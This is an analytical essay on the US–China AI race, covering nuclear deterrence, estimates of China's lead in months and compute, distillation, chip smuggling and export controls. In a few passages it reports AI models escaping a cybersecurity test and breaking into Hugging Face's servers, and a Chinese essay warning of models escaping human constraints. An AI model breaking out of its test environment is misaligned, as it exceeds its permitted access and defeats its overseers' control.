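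Others think AI could bring a disarming strike's chance of success close enough to certainty. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* argues that AI-assisted research could change the balance by the mid-2030s. Lalwani accepts that a very fast takeoff, in which AI goes from human level to far beyond it before rivals can respond, could change the outcome. The countermeasures take time, though netting takes much less than submarines. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* takes the middle position that a large technological lead would probably make a disarming strike possible, but not certain enough to justify the risk.

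Supporters of the stronger view can always appeal to inventions that nobody has thought of yet. Fearon objects that an AI with unlimited powers would also undermine the case for racing. No system of accountability could make anyone safe to trust with such powers, including one's own government, so the rational policy would be to stop everyone from building it. If its powers have limits, a careful defender can probably still survive a first strike. Glaser recalls in *The End of MAD* that Cold War analysts reached the same view of the superpowers, which remained vulnerable to each other however hard they tried to change that.

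### Acting before it is too late

A rival that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent has reason to act while it still has one. SLDinfo's *AI and International Security* (2026) summarises a model with two cases. If AI's benefits are gradual, the country that is behind loses more by fighting than by falling somewhat further behind. If they are abrupt and decisive, it must strike soon or accept permanent inferiority. Assuming a decisive advantage therefore makes the race seem worth winning, but it also implies a greater risk of war before anyone has won.

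Rendall and colleagues note that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, so each side may misjudge what the other has. Even unfounded fears of a first strike could make leaders quick to fire in a crisis. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), also by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, describes nuclear powers moving towards hair-trigger alert and taking ever more ambiguous signs of attack seriously. A false alarm could then start a war despite each side's deterrent.

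Sarah Kreps, another contributor to the RAND collection, thinks the greatest danger lies in a long period of uncertainty before human-level AI, when states can't tell what their rivals have, and that a faster and more transparent race might shorten it. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, argues in the same collection that competitive pressure makes developers cut corners, and that a state about to lose its deterrent may feel compelled to strike. Kreps's argument depends heavily on transparency, but two countries that each hope for a decisive advantage have strong reasons to hide their progress. Speed without openness would leave them less time to correct a mistake.

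History suggests that governments consider such attacks more often than they carry them out. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes two attacks that never took place: Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s.

The same restraint may affect the country in the lead. The United States alone had nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and didn't use that monopoly to stop the Soviet Union from building its own. A lead in AI might be shorter, and some analysts expect espionage to erase it quickly. Before the lead ended, the leader would have to build the new weapons, come to trust them, and decide to use them or threaten to. A threat might be enough, but only if the rival could see that its own forces were helpless.

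### Being ahead and being better off

An advantage that falls short of decisive can still be large, and Mateusz's essay is useful for thinking about that case. It breaks the argument for racing into four theses, which supporters often treat as one:

1. AI could, in principle, give a superpower a decisive strategic advantage.
2. It would be good for the United States to gain that advantage first, other things being equal.
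3. The United States can do so in present conditions, and soon enough to justify the investment.
4. Trying to do so is America's best way to secure the future influence of its values, even after rivals respond.

Someone can accept the first two theses and reject the others. The evidence on submarines and factories bears mainly on the third. The fourth requires a comparison with what would have happened without a race, but supporters often compare America with China instead. Suppose American security stands at 70 out of 100 and China's at 60, and a race that leaves both countries on hair-trigger alert lowers America's to 50 and China's to 20. America's lead would triple from 10 points to 30, even though Americans would be less safe than before.

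Mateusz also complains that advocates rarely explain how the United States would use a lead that wasn't decisive. Amodei is an exception. He has proposed that a coalition of democracies offer other countries a share in AI's benefits in return for their support, a plan that relies more on bargaining than on disarming anyone.

*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research institute, gives a fuller account of how AI might turn into power, through five mechanisms: economic growth and productive capacity, influence over the world's information, new military capabilities, loss of control or large-scale misalignment (AI pursuing aims its developers did not intend), and domestic and international political effects. A country can lose power through these mechanisms as well as gain it. Loss of control is the clearest example, but a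 country would also be weaker if rapid automation caused its society to break down, and the report recommends programmes to limit the disruption.

CNAS applies the framework to four phases: both countries are pursuing human-level AI, one is about to reach it, one has it, and both have it. The phases may blur because nobody may be able to tell exactly when a system reaches human level. Having the technology would not "automatically convert to geopolitical dominance". A government would have to find valuable tasks that the technology could do more cheaply than other means, and sometimes it would fail. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, likewise expects the first country with human-level AI to gain real military advantages, but smaller ones than people tend to assume.

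The economic mechanism may matter most in the long run. In a paper on international security, OpenAI argues that general-purpose technologies and economic strength have often shifted the balance of power more than particular weapons have. Its examples include the marine chronometer, the telegraph and the steamship, but all of them predate 1945, when a richer country could turn its wealth into an army large enough to conquer a poorer one. Nuclear weapons largely removed that option against countries that have them. Wealth would still help the United States in a fight over Taiwan, for example, though a nuclear-armed loser could always escalate.

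### Whether a lost lead is lost for good

In September 2026 the columnist Marc Thiessen argued in *The AI danger that matters most?* that falling behind in AI would be worse than falling behind in missiles during the Cold War, because a country short of missiles could build more. He quoted Chris Brose, president of the weapons company Anduril, who said that "there's such a thing as losing a lead that is never recoverable". The argument is that recursive self-improvement would let the country with the better AI improve it faster than its rival could.

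Suppose China scores 100 on some measure of AI capability and the United States scores 70. China's score grows by 50% a year. If American developers have only their own weaker AI to help them, their score grows by 30% a year. If they copy Chinese methods, which is easier than inventing them, it grows by 80% a year until they catch up.

| Year | China, 50% a year | United States without copying, 30% | United States with copying, 80% |
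|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 70 | 70 |
| 1 | 150 | 91 | 126 |
| 2 | 225 | 118 | 227 |

Without copying, the United States starts about 16 months behind and is about four years behind after five years. If it copies, it catches up in two years, but then has little left to copy and has to do more of its own research.

Self-improvement alone is not enough to produce the first result. If both countries improved by 50% a year, each using its own AI, the gap on the scale would keep widening, but the United States would stay between ten and eleven months behind. For Brose to be right, better AI must keep raising the rate of improvement despite chip shortages and the time that experiments take. The leader must also keep its methods secret. CNAS evidently thinks either country could steal from the other, since it advises Washington to prepare to reverse-engineer or steal human-level AI if China gets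 it first.

Sytsma tested similar conditions by simulating two competing economies under thousands of combinations of assumptions. The gap tended to close in about a fifth of the runs. In 39% to 62% of all runs, depending on the length of the head start and how quickly investment responded, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. These figures shouldn't be read as probabilities, because they depend on the range of values Sytsma chose. AI's technological lead was self-reinforcing in 96% of the extreme cases, and the chosen range built such feedback into more than 60% of all runs. The model also leaves out loss of control over AI.

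The simulations help show when a follower can recover. Sytsma let the follower respond once the leader was five times richer, through measures such as restricting the leader's access to chips and slowing its construction of data centres. The toughest version of this policy prevented a 100-fold gap in 93% of the extreme cases without self-reinforcing AI progress, but in only 12% of those with it. Brose's warning therefore fits a world in which AI self-improvement has taken hold. Even there, the 100-fold gap took about ten years to appear on average, and a nuclear-armed rival would probably not stay passive for that long.

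Brose combined the warning with a call to be "as careful about it as humanly possible", and Thiessen used it to oppose a freeze on development. Both opposed slowing AI development, but neither argued for speeding it up.

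## China's aims and the size of the American lead

Brose's warning matters only if China is trying to overtake the United States and has a realistic chance of doing so. Chinese leaders might want to build human-level AI first. They might instead be content to stay a few months behind at much lower cost, or care most about spreading AI through factories and the armed forces. Only the first aim would make this a race in the strict sense, where each side sets its pace mainly to get there first.

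### What Beijing is paying for

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers want a general-purpose technology to make other industries more productive, and are not aiming for AGI (*Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, 2026). Their main programme, AI Plus (AI+), promotes the use of AI in manufacturing, health care, education, scientific research and government services. Chan wrote a month earlier, in Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, that Chinese developers are competing to get more out of each chip, win users, and put AI into cars, phones and robots, rather than to reach AGI.

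China does have what Chan calls a "Manhattan Project-like program". The congressional commission used almost the same words for its AGI proposal, but the Chinese programme is for making chips. Chips would serve any of the three aims, so the programme isn't evidence of which one Beijing prefers.

Chinese officials' statements about AGI are less telling because American export controls and a shortage of capital keep Chinese companies from building at American scale. A government that badly wanted to reach AGI first but couldn't get enough chips might also talk mostly about efficiency and adoption.

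China's decision to restrict imports of the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip, is better evidence because Beijing controlled it. China imposed the restrictions to protect its own chipmakers when Washington relaxed its rules on the chip. A government that expected human-level AI within two or three years, and meant to get there first, would probably have taken the chips. The decision counts less against a long-term ambition to lead, since a government that expected the contest to last for decades might well have refused them.

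### What the laboratories want

Some Chinese companies are more ambitious than their government. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, and Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, both talk about AGI. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that others now talk about self-improving AI. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". These companies give jacquesthibs the impression that they have come to believe in human-level AI but not yet in superintelligence.

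Executives want to impress investors, so such statements may overstate their research. Even so, a Chinese laboratory could start a cycle of AI self-improvement without the Chinese government deciding to race, and American planners have to allow for that.

In practice, Chinese AI companies behave more like close followers, which saves them money because the leader pays for most of the failed experiments. They design models that need less computation, give many of them away, and train some of them partly on the outputs of American models (distillation). When DeepSeek released its V4 model, it acknowledged trailing the best American systems by roughly three to six months, according to The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*.

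### A warning in the Party's journal

On 16 November 2026 Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published the essay *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to meet the practical challenges of global AI governance") under the byline Qing Yuan. Qing Yuan (2026) wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect and might even threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in an outlet this authoritative. Some Chinese readers take the term translated here as "intelligence explosion" more loosely, as an "intelligence burst".

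Qing Yuan proposed better tools for detecting risks, firm red lines, help for poorer countries, and international cooperation that would start with uncontroversial subjects such as disaster relief. Qing Yuan also asked governments to leave industry room to experiment and criticised unnamed countries for imposing export controls. The essay contains no call for a slowdown.

Zhong Yan (2026) had addressed that point in a July article on the journal's website, *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who takes the blame if AI gets out of control?"), after OpenAI models broke out of a cybersecurity test and into the servers of Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. The article concluded that the answer was to govern AI faster while developing it, and certainly not to refuse to develop it.

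The November essay may express only the journal's view, but it is still some evidence against the claim that the Party doesn't take loss of control seriously. It is much weaker evidence that China would slow down if America did, since neither writer proposes slowing down under any conditions.

### The armed forces

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) has clearer ambitions. Anthropic says PLA strategists see "intelligentization" as the way to catch up with the American military and eventually surpass it. CEPA's *China Bets Big on Military AI* describes one concept, multi-domain precision warfare, in which AI would combine data from many sources to find weak points in an enemy's networks, which precision weapons would then hit. AFPC's *Defense Technology Briefing Issue 26* reports that PLA strategists expect autonomous systems to dominate future wars with little human intervention.

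Chinese specialists are less confident about the present. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) read dozens of Chinese-language journal articles for the CSET paper *China's Military AI Roadblocks*. He told the Lawfare podcast that Chinese experts worry that they are still behind the United States and that the gap may be widening. They have trouble developing individual parts of an AI-assisted kill chain, though they hope to leapfrog the Americans in the longer run.

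Chinese military researchers also worry that American AI could help find and strike China's nuclear missiles, according to a New York Times review of more than 100 Chinese studies described in Stanciuc (2026), *China’s military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles*. This is a typical security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to make itself safer alarm another, and both arm. Chinese officers who read American essays about disarming a nuclear rival have reason to want AI of their own, whether or not anyone in Beijing cares about being first to AGI.

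The PLA's plans mostly concern using AI in war, and they would make sense for a country that never expected to lead at the frontier. Together with AI Plus and the limits on chip imports, they suggest that the Chinese state wants to apply AI widely and not fall far behind, though a few companies are more ambitious. But a close follower could overtake the leader, so the size of the American lead matters whatever China's present aims are.

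### The lead in months

Most recent estimates put the best Chinese models three to nine months behind the best American ones. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* cites a four-month estimate from Mozilla, which has long promoted open-source software. The Cipher Brief cites an estimate of about seven months from Epoch AI, an independent research group. A speaker in Stanford FSI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security* said six to nine months. The American experts' August estimate of about six months or less falls near the middle of the range.

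Other analysts measure the gap in percentages, and their figures suggest that it is closing quickly. Bloomberg Intelligence found that Chinese models performed 6% worse than American ones in June 2026, compared with 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put the gap at around 3%.

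The percentage gap between American and Chinese test scores can shrink even if Chinese models stay the same number of months behind. Suppose the best American score on a test rises from 50 to 60 out of 100 in six months, and later, near the top of the scale, from 90 to 95 in six months. A Chinese model six months behind would score about 17% lower at the end of the first period and about 5% lower at the end of the second.

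The lead also varies by task, and on some tests it has disappeared. Zhou (2026), in *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建* ("From technological change to global governance"), argues that the gap keeps narrowing. Zhou reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked fourth among 189 models in one overall comparison, and that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos 5 on a test of reasoning about software vulnerabilities. The second result matters because a few months of sole access could be most valuable for hacking. However, doing well on one benchmark doesn't show that a model can break into a defended network, and OpenAI has since released its GPT-6 models.

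In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) ask how large the gap would become if American companies slowed down, which may matter more than today's gap in deciding whether to slow. They divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part, which comes from domestic chips, talent and data, and a part that comes from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation, espionage and the use of American models in research. If American progress slowed, Chinese developers would gain less from the United States, so they might take more than six months to close a six-month gap.

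A lead in months also doesn't measure how dangerous the follower's models are. The speaker at Stanford pointed out that even if China stays six to nine months behind, its models will eventually pass certain capability thresholds. If a Chinese model can shut down a power grid, a better American model may do little to reduce the danger.

### The lead in compute

The American lead in computing power is much larger. Anthropic cites figures showing that Huawei, China's leading chipmaker, will produce 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% as much in 2027. It also cites an estimate that America would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if Washington tightened its controls. Anthropic credits the first set of figures to "an analysis" of the two chipmakers' roadmaps and the second estimate to "one study", but doesn't say who produced either. The company competes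 with Chinese laboratories and campaigns for tighter controls, so it had reason to choose figures that support its case for them.

*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack 2026), written for the research group Forethought, puts the current American advantage at about nine to one. The table converts all these estimates into ratios.

| What the comparison counts | American advantage | Who gives the figure |
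|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's output and Huawei's, 2026 | 25 to 1 | Analysis cited by Anthropic |
| Nvidia's output and Huawei's, 2027 | 50 to 1 | Analysis cited by Anthropic |
| Each country's compute, if controls tighten | 11 to 1 | Study cited by Anthropic |
| Each country's compute, October 2026 | 9 to 1 | Parrack |
| One leading laboratory in each country | 3.5 to 1 | Parrack |

Comparing Huawei with Nvidia makes China look weakest because it leaves out most of the compute that Chinese companies use. Huawei supplied about a fifth of China's AI chips in 2025. Other Chinese firms supplied another fifth, and Chinese companies also buy, smuggle or rent foreign chips. The comparison leaves out some American compute too, since Google and Amazon make their own chips.

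The last ratio is probably the most relevant to who reaches a new capability first, because individual laboratories, rather than countries, train models. Parrack estimates that 3.5 times the compute makes research about 1.9 times as fast, since researchers can't do all their work in parallel. The speedup is roughly the square root of the compute ratio, and by that rule a laboratory would need four times the compute to work twice as fast.

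Parrack also considers the objection that Beijing could pool China's chips in one project while American companies kept competing. If China's leading laboratory has less than about 29% of the country's compute (1 ÷ 3.5), pooling all of it would give the Chinese project more compute than its American counterpart has.

A country also needs compute to run the models it has trained. If the United States had nine units of compute and China had one, and China spent half of its unit on research, the United States could match that research and have 8.5 units left to run AI in its economy and armed forces. China would have half a unit left, so the American advantage in running AI would be 17 to one. Parrack therefore regards compute as America's real advantage. The American lead is worth several years in compute but only a few months in research.

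### Robots, open models and electricity

Other comparisons favour China. *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think* divides the rivalry into five races, including races to integrate AI into security organisations and the economy. It finds that the United States has at best a narrow lead in the race to AGI and a weaker position in the other four.

Developers download Chinese open models more often than American ones. China also uses more industrial robots than the rest of the world combined, according to the Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race*. Unitree, a Chinese company, says it made more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025. That year China added over 540 gigawatts of generating capacity, about 80% of it solar and wind. In four years it has built as much capacity as the whole American grid, but spare electricity does little for AI without chips to use it.

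American companies are investing far more in data centres than Chinese companies. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend a total of $650 billion in 2026, while Alibaba planned to spend about $53 billion over three years. Neither country has a clear lead in AI adoption. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* finds that surveys give conflicting results, depending on who is surveyed and what counts as use.

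In a war in the next few years, strength in making robots, batteries and sensors could matter as much as the quality of AI models, because a country that builds these in huge numbers can probably mass-produce drones too.

### A new missile gap?

Vagle (2026) argues in *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap* that people misread Beijing's capabilities when they claim that China would "win the AI race" if American companies adopted pacing (deliberately advancing more slowly than they could). The compute figures are the best support for Vagle's argument. If a Chinese laboratory has less than a third of an American rival's compute and relies partly on copying, it is unlikely to race ahead as soon as the rival slows down.

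The original missile gap shows how such a fear can grow. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in 1957, American intelligence agencies forecast that the Soviets would have hundreds of intercontinental missiles within a few years. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1960. By September 1961, the agencies had spy satellite photographs and had cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers. The United States was ahead, but it still went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

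The comparison isn't exact. Kennedy told voters that their country was falling behind, whereas most Americans who warn about China today accept that the United States is ahead and fear it will lose its lead. A mistake may also be harder to correct now, if Thiessen is right that a lost lead in AI could be permanent.

The best reply to Vagle is that China may be stronger than it looks. A satellite can photograph a missile launcher or a data centre, but not the AI model running in the data centre. Outsiders know a lot about Chinese models because they can download them, but Fedasiuk (2026), in *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*, expects the most powerful ones to stop being freely available. American intelligence has also underestimated a rival before. In September 1949, about three weeks after the first Soviet atomic test, the CIA still thought the Soviets would most likely get the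 bomb in mid-1953. Soviet spies inside the American project had helped them build it sooner.

Secrecy could also hide a larger American lead. One of the two OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face was more capable than anything the company had released.

Chinese companies can also evade limits on chips. Federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion of servers to China. Alibaba and ByteDance have trained leading models on restricted American chips in Southeast Asian data centres. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia. That is about a sixth of what Alibaba plans to spend on AI in an average year, but less than 0.5% of what the four American companies planned to spend in 2026. Smuggling on this scale can keep a laboratory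 close behind, but it does not bring China close to parity.

Theft is a more serious problem for Vagle's argument. A country with a ninth of America's compute can't easily train the best model, but it could run a stolen copy. Moving faster wouldn't prevent theft, because each new American model would also be worth stealing.

The American atomic bomb project continued even after its feared rival turned out to be far behind. It began largely because scientists, many of them refugees from Europe, feared that Germany would build a bomb first. In late 1944 an Allied intelligence mission found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near having one. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project soon afterwards because its original purpose was gone, but almost all the other scientists stayed. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the United States tested its first bomb in July.

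Those who carried on had other reasons by then. The war with Japan continued, the government had spent nearly $2 billion, and some officials were already thinking about the Soviet Union. A supporter of speed can fairly add that the Soviet bomb of 1949 would have looked much worse if the Americans had stopped.

The case of the German bomb suggests that learning a rival is behind may not slow a large programme once there are other reasons to continue it. President Trump already treats America's large lead as a reason to press on. The case doesn't show that the United States can ignore China's laboratories, which are much closer to the frontier than Germany's physicists were to a bomb.

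## Whether faster development widens the lead

Chinese laboratories are close enough behind American ones to benefit from American progress. When an American company releases a better model, Chinese developers can study it, copy some of its abilities and cite it to persuade investors or officials to spend more. Speeding up American development therefore tends to help China reach human-level systems sooner too, and the American lead grows only by the part of the speed-up that China doesn't share.

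### The arithmetic

Suppose American developers reach some capability s months earlier than they otherwise would. If China gains a share b of that speed-up, China reaches the same capability b × s months earlier. The American lead then changes by s − (b × s), or (1 − b) × s, months.

If the lead is eight months, the speed-up is four months and b is 0.75, China arrives three months earlier and the lead grows to nine months. Everyone also has four months less to prepare. The table shows the results for other values of b. All these numbers are illustrative.

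| China's share of the speed-up (b) | China arrives earlier by | Lead after a four-month speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 months | 12 months |
| 0.5 | 2 months | 10 months |
| 0.75 | 3 months | 9 months |
| 1 | 4 months | 8 months |
| 1.25 | 5 months | 7 months |

Anyone who says that the United States must go faster to extend its lead assumes that b is well below 1. If b is above 1, speeding up shrinks the lead. Copying alone would rarely push b above 1, because a laboratory that only copied would always finish a fixed time after the original, which makes b exactly 1. American speed would probably push b above 1 only if it provoked extra Chinese effort or came from skipping precautions that make models harder to steal.

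The formula also applies to slowing down. If American developers arrived four months later and b were still 0.75, the lead would fall by only one month. But b would probably be lower for a slowdown, since Chinese laboratories would keep what they had already copied.

We can roughly gauge b by looking at how the lead changed as American progress accelerated. Scharre put the lead at six to 12 months in October 2025, and most recent estimates are between three and nine months. Yet METR judged in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving at nearly twice their historical rate. If little of that progress had reached China, the lead should have grown. This is weak evidence, because the estimates come from different people using different methods, and Chinese companies were also improving for reasons unrelated to American progress.

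### Copying through distillation

To distil a model, a developer sends it a huge number of questions, records the answers and trains another model to imitate them. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to Defense One (2026). That averages about 670 exchanges per account, no more than a busy programmer might have, which helps explain why such accounts are hard to spot.

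The White House took up the complaint on 23 April, when Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told government departments that foreign entities, mostly in China, were running "industrial-scale" campaigns to extract the abilities of American models. But he also wrote in the memorandum, which Asia Times quoted, that the resulting models "do not replicate the full performance of the original". This shortfall limits how close distillation can bring a follower, but it doesn't make b small, because a laboratory that always ends up six months behind the model it copies still gains all of any American speed-up.

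In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI went further in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They described distillation as the core of the development strategy at six Chinese companies and said it gave the companies "significantly shorter" development times. They also said Moonshot had used data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for its software work. This is a separate kind of spillover, because a better American tool can make Chinese engineers more productive even if they copy nothing.

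In the advisory, the agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3. But DeepSeek released the original versions of R1 and V3 before either American model came out, so the American models could at most have helped with later versions.

Others doubt the accusations themselves. Shen's *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (2026) reported in July that researchers thought the claims about K3 lacked evidence, and that some pointed to the model's technical innovations. China's Commerce Ministry said the American charges had no basis in fact or law, according to Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026) ("Anthropic says Chinese models leaked Chinese users' data to its models for 'distillation' training").

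In May, Ding wrote in ChinAI that Chinese dependence on distillation was among Anthropic's unfounded assumptions. But his supporting footnote is mostly about other matters. In it, he warns that Anthropic's broad language could hurt American AI developers, and he questions whether a company that paid $1.5 billion to settle accusations of book piracy is the right one to complain. Both points are reasonable, but neither helps estimate how much slower Chinese laboratories would be without the outputs of American models.

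Better evidence on that comes from Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, which had planned to release its GLM-5.5 model in November 2026. It missed the date partly because American companies had got better at blocking distillation, according to an unnamed source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Before the latest chip restrictions, the company had hoped to finish by the end of the year, a delay of a month or two from all causes. So distillation does seem to matter, at least to Z.AI. But in November the company also released GLM-5.4, which it says performs as well as models three or four times its size because of a new design. Chinese laboratories can evidently make some progress on their own.

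Distillation also works only on models that outsiders can query. If American developers speed up work on a model they keep internal, China gains nothing through distillation until they release it.

### Theft, papers, people and rented chips

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model. Such theft could hurt the American lead more than the alleged distillation, which uses only a model's answers. If Chinese spies copied every new model a month after its completion, the lead in models would be one month however fast American developers worked, and b would be 1. President Trump ordered the government in June 2026 to protect frontier models from foreign theft, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster*. Outsiders can't easily judge how well the laboratories would resist a determined intelligence service.

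A Chinese laboratory with enough chips can use a published method without spying, as soon as its engineers understand it, so b is close to 1 for that part of American progress. But American companies also use Chinese models. Ding notes that the American company Perplexity has offered its customers Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and a version of DeepSeek's R1 retrained to remove censorship.

Researchers who return to China take knowledge with them. tilmanr and Schaeffer list them among the American sources of Chinese capability, along with espionage and purchases of reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks on which developers train models. But restricting the movement of staff could easily backfire. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (2025), Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, told a Senate subcommittee that the United States benefits enormously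 from foreign talent, including many Chinese nationals, and that China's talent base is less vulnerable to disruption. Chhabra generally favours a hard line on China, which makes this concession somewhat more credible.

Chinese companies can rent chips abroad whether or not American developers speed up, so renting mainly shortens the lead at any given American pace. Renting also raises b when the American speed-up comes from newer or more plentiful chips that Chinese companies can rent too.

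Faster American development might also make Beijing try harder. Chhabra's testimony quotes Xi Jinping telling the Politburo in April 2025 to "face up to the gap" in AI and "firmly seize the initiative". Anthropic reports that after Mythos Preview came out, one Chinese cybersecurity analyst wrote that China was "still sharpening our swords" while the other side had mounted a Gatling gun. This alarm could increase spending. But China began its large chip programmes years before Mythos, and extra money is of limited use to a laboratory that can't get more chips. Any extra effort provoked by American speed therefore seems more likely to raise b over a decade than over the next year or two.

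### Delaying China

Washington can also lengthen the lead by delaying China, and each month of delay adds a full month to the lead. If b is 0.75, meaning that China arrives 0.75 months earlier for each month American developers speed up, gaining six months of lead through speed alone would require American developers to reach human-level systems 24 months earlier.

Chhabra called access to advanced chips and the tools for making them the "single most significant, controllable factor" in whether China could close the gap, and urged senators to resist exports of chips like Nvidia's H200. Six weeks later the administration loosened the rules on those chips. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* explains that officials now consider each licence application individually instead of presuming that they will refuse it.

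In November 2026, however, the administration tightened its chip controls. The existing controls covered chip sales, but a Chinese company could still rent time on restricted chips in a data centre in Malaysia, for example. The House of Representatives had voted 369 to 22 in January to close that gap, but the bill stalled in the Senate. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) then acted without new legislation to stop companies from getting around the controls "through remote computing arrangements" (BIS, 2026).

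According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter needs a licence when it knows that advanced chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, or about 760 Nvidia H100 chips. This limit is low, because frontier developers use hundreds of thousands of chips. The rule counts networked data centres together if they work as one, which makes it harder to stay below the threshold by splitting the work among several sites.

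The rule took effect on 19 November and gives data centres that already serve such customers 90 days to get a licence. It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies.

Early reports suggest the rule could have a large effect. According to unnamed sources cited in The Business Times, Moonshot expects the time between its major models to grow from the usual six months to 12 or more if it loses all access to overseas computing power. Z.AI's delayed model could slip into 2027. Alibaba said the rule might affect some of its plans for data centres abroad, but that it was still assessing the effects (ChinaTechNews' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026)). These forecasts date from the first days of the rule, which officials have barely begun to enforce. Moonshot's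 forecast also assumes a complete loss of access, but the rule allows for licences and small contracts.

Measures against distillation and theft can lengthen the lead and reduce b. The NSA, CISA and FBI advised companies to look for suspicious patterns of use, share what they find with one another and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. Altered answers could also reach honest customers whom a company wrongly suspects. In April a House committee approved a bill to create a public list of distillers and authorise sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. Strict limits on who can see code and weights make laboratories more secure but slow their research. If b is high, though, losing a little speed shortens the United States' lead only slightly.

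### A lead of 12 to 24 months

Anthropic claimed in May 2026 that the United States and its allies might be able to "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. To do so, they would have to stop chip smuggling, end Chinese access to foreign data centres, tighten controls on chipmaking equipment and curb distillation. The company also recommended promoting exports of American AI, but it didn't call for developing frontier models sooner.

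The paper presents the range as part of a scenario and doesn't show how Anthropic arrived at it. If the lead was six months when the paper came out, then for it to reach 12 months two years later, China would have to make 18 months' worth of American progress in those 24 months, or move at three-quarters of the American pace. For the lead to reach 24 months, China would have to move at only a quarter of the American pace.

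If Moonshot released models half as often, with the same improvement each time, its pace would fall by half. Two years at that reduced pace across all Chinese laboratories would produce an American lead of about 18 months, in the middle of Anthropic's range. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory's compute makes its research 1.9 times as fast as a Chinese rival's, which gives nearly the same answer. So Anthropic's claim is plausible if China has to rely on its own chips and ideas. But American companies already have a large compute advantage, and the lead is still only several months. Chinese researchers must be getting more out of each chip, or a lot of American progress must be reaching them. Anthropic mostly attributes the small lead to leaks. If Chinese efficiency explains more of it than Anthropic thinks, closing the leaks will achieve less than the company hopes.

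### What controls might cost

Ding objects to chip controls mainly because they may speed up China's development of advanced chips and lead suppliers to reorganise so that future controls no longer work. The United States would then have a longer lead for a few years and a shorter one later. He thinks this drawback matters more if AI takes at least a decade to change national power, as he expects.

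Anthropic replies that Beijing was investing heavily in chips before the controls, and that there is little evidence that China is catching up. Even an executive at a large Chinese cloud company dismissed the worry that importing American chips would slow China's drive for self-sufficiency. Beijing's restrictions on the H200 also suggest that it would pursue self-sufficiency whatever Washington did, though losing access to foreign chips may be part of the reason. Equipment is probably a bigger constraint than motivation. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, and China can't legally buy them. As long as that is true, stronger motivation will not quickly lead to competitive chips.

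A shortage of chips may also lead Chinese laboratories to use them more efficiently, as Z.AI says it has done with GLM-5.4. Anthropic answers that finding efficient methods takes many experiments, which also need chips. That is probably right on average, but one good idea from a small laboratory can still spread quickly.

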